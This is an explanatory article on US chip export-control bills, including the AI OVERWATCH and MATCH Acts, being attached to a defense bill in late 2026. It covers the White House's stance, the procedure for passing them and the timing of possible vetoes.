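The White House was opposed in 2025 but took a less definite position in 2026. As of mid-July, it had not publicly stated a view on the three bills. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had told senators in June that controls on chipmaking equipment were crucial to America's lead, but he was speaking about the controls in general. By November 11, the White House had contributed language on remote access but had not endorsed the package.

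Mint reported around December 5 that the White House had signaled it would support some of the measures, but did not specify which. But the same article also described a possible showdown between Congress and Trump, and cited US officials who thought he was unlikely to change course without pressure. These accounts are compatible if his staff have accepted part of the package and he has not committed himself.

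Trump spoke mostly about Huang and did not say whether he would sign the bills. On December 3 he compared Huang to Babe Ruth on social media, then told *The New York Times* that Republicans should feel "free" to investigate him. The next day he said everyone wanted national security but that "at some point, we are going to have to get back to making chips".

Eastland noted that the White House usually lobbies for its last changes during the negotiation, a stage the bills had just passed. They came through with few changes. The main known change allowed foreign toolmakers to apply for permission to service machines in China. The White House may have asked for that, but so may the companies and the European governments that opposed the bill.

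### The case for a defense bill without chip measures

Nvidia's supporters want a defense bill without the chip provisions because they think the provisions are harmful. Even someone who likes the bills could object to passing them this way, because members will not get a separate vote on any of the three. A senator who supports chip tracking but thinks the MATCH Act treats the Dutch badly must accept both or vote against the whole defense bill.

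Private drafting also makes mistakes harder to catch. Earlier versions of the chip bills contained apparent errors, including a reference to the wrong section of the export regulations and a 30-day deadline that did not match a 60-day waiting period. Lawyers outside Congress could find these errors because sponsors had published the text. If negotiators release the final version only days before the votes, companies and allied governments will have little time to point out similar ones.

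Chip provisions might also delay laws the military needs, though in 2026 other disputes have caused most of the delay. Democrats blocked the Senate's version of the defense bill in July over Iran and cost. On December 5, lawmakers were still arguing over Iran and military cooperation with Israel, according to Yeni Safak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*.

Supporters can answer that the three bills had months of public scrutiny and that the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted on all of them. Congress has also long made export policy through defense bills. It used them to take satellite licensing away from the Commerce Department in 1998 and to pass the Export Control Reform Act in 2018. That act delegated power over export controls to the president, and the delegation would stay in place if Congress refused to use the defense bill now.

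This explanation is weaker for the changes lawmakers made after those votes. In July, for instance, the Senate's managers were shortening the AI OVERWATCH Act's ban on the most advanced chips from two years to 18 months, according to the item reposted by Senator Jim Banks's office. The committee's 42–2 vote in January therefore does not show how members would have voted on the terms reportedly cleared in December.

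### What still had to happen on December 5?

The negotiators had not released the final text, and neither chamber had voted on it. On December 3 Thune took a procedural step toward combining the defense bill, temporary government funding and a farm bill in a shell bill, whose original contents the Senate would replace. Government funding was due to run out on December 11. Thune said the text could come out that weekend but negotiators were still working on the deal.

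Combining the bills would make it harder for Trump to veto the chip measures, because the package also keeps the government open. But the measures could now fail because of a disagreement about Iran or farm policy. Even Warren, one of their main supporters, might have a reason to oppose the package, because she was among 12 senators who asked leaders to remove the provisions on cooperation with Israel.

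Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defense bill because he wants more military spending and money for the Iran war. West is probably right about Trump's incentives, but Trump vetoed the defense bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode the veto.

Timing could matter more this year. If a president neither signs nor vetoes a bill within the ten days allowed, not counting Sundays, it becomes law as long as Congress is in session. If Congress has adjourned for good, the bill fails and nobody can override him, which is called a pocket veto. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027:

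- If the bill reaches Trump on December 15, his time runs out on December 26, which leaves about a week for an override.
- If it reaches him on December 22, his time runs out on January 2, which leaves almost none.
- If it reaches him on December 23, his time runs out on January 4, after this Congress has ended, so he could use a pocket veto.

If the package fails, the three bills will expire with this Congress, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in January. Democrats will control both chambers then, but Trump could veto a standalone chip bill without also vetoing military pay.
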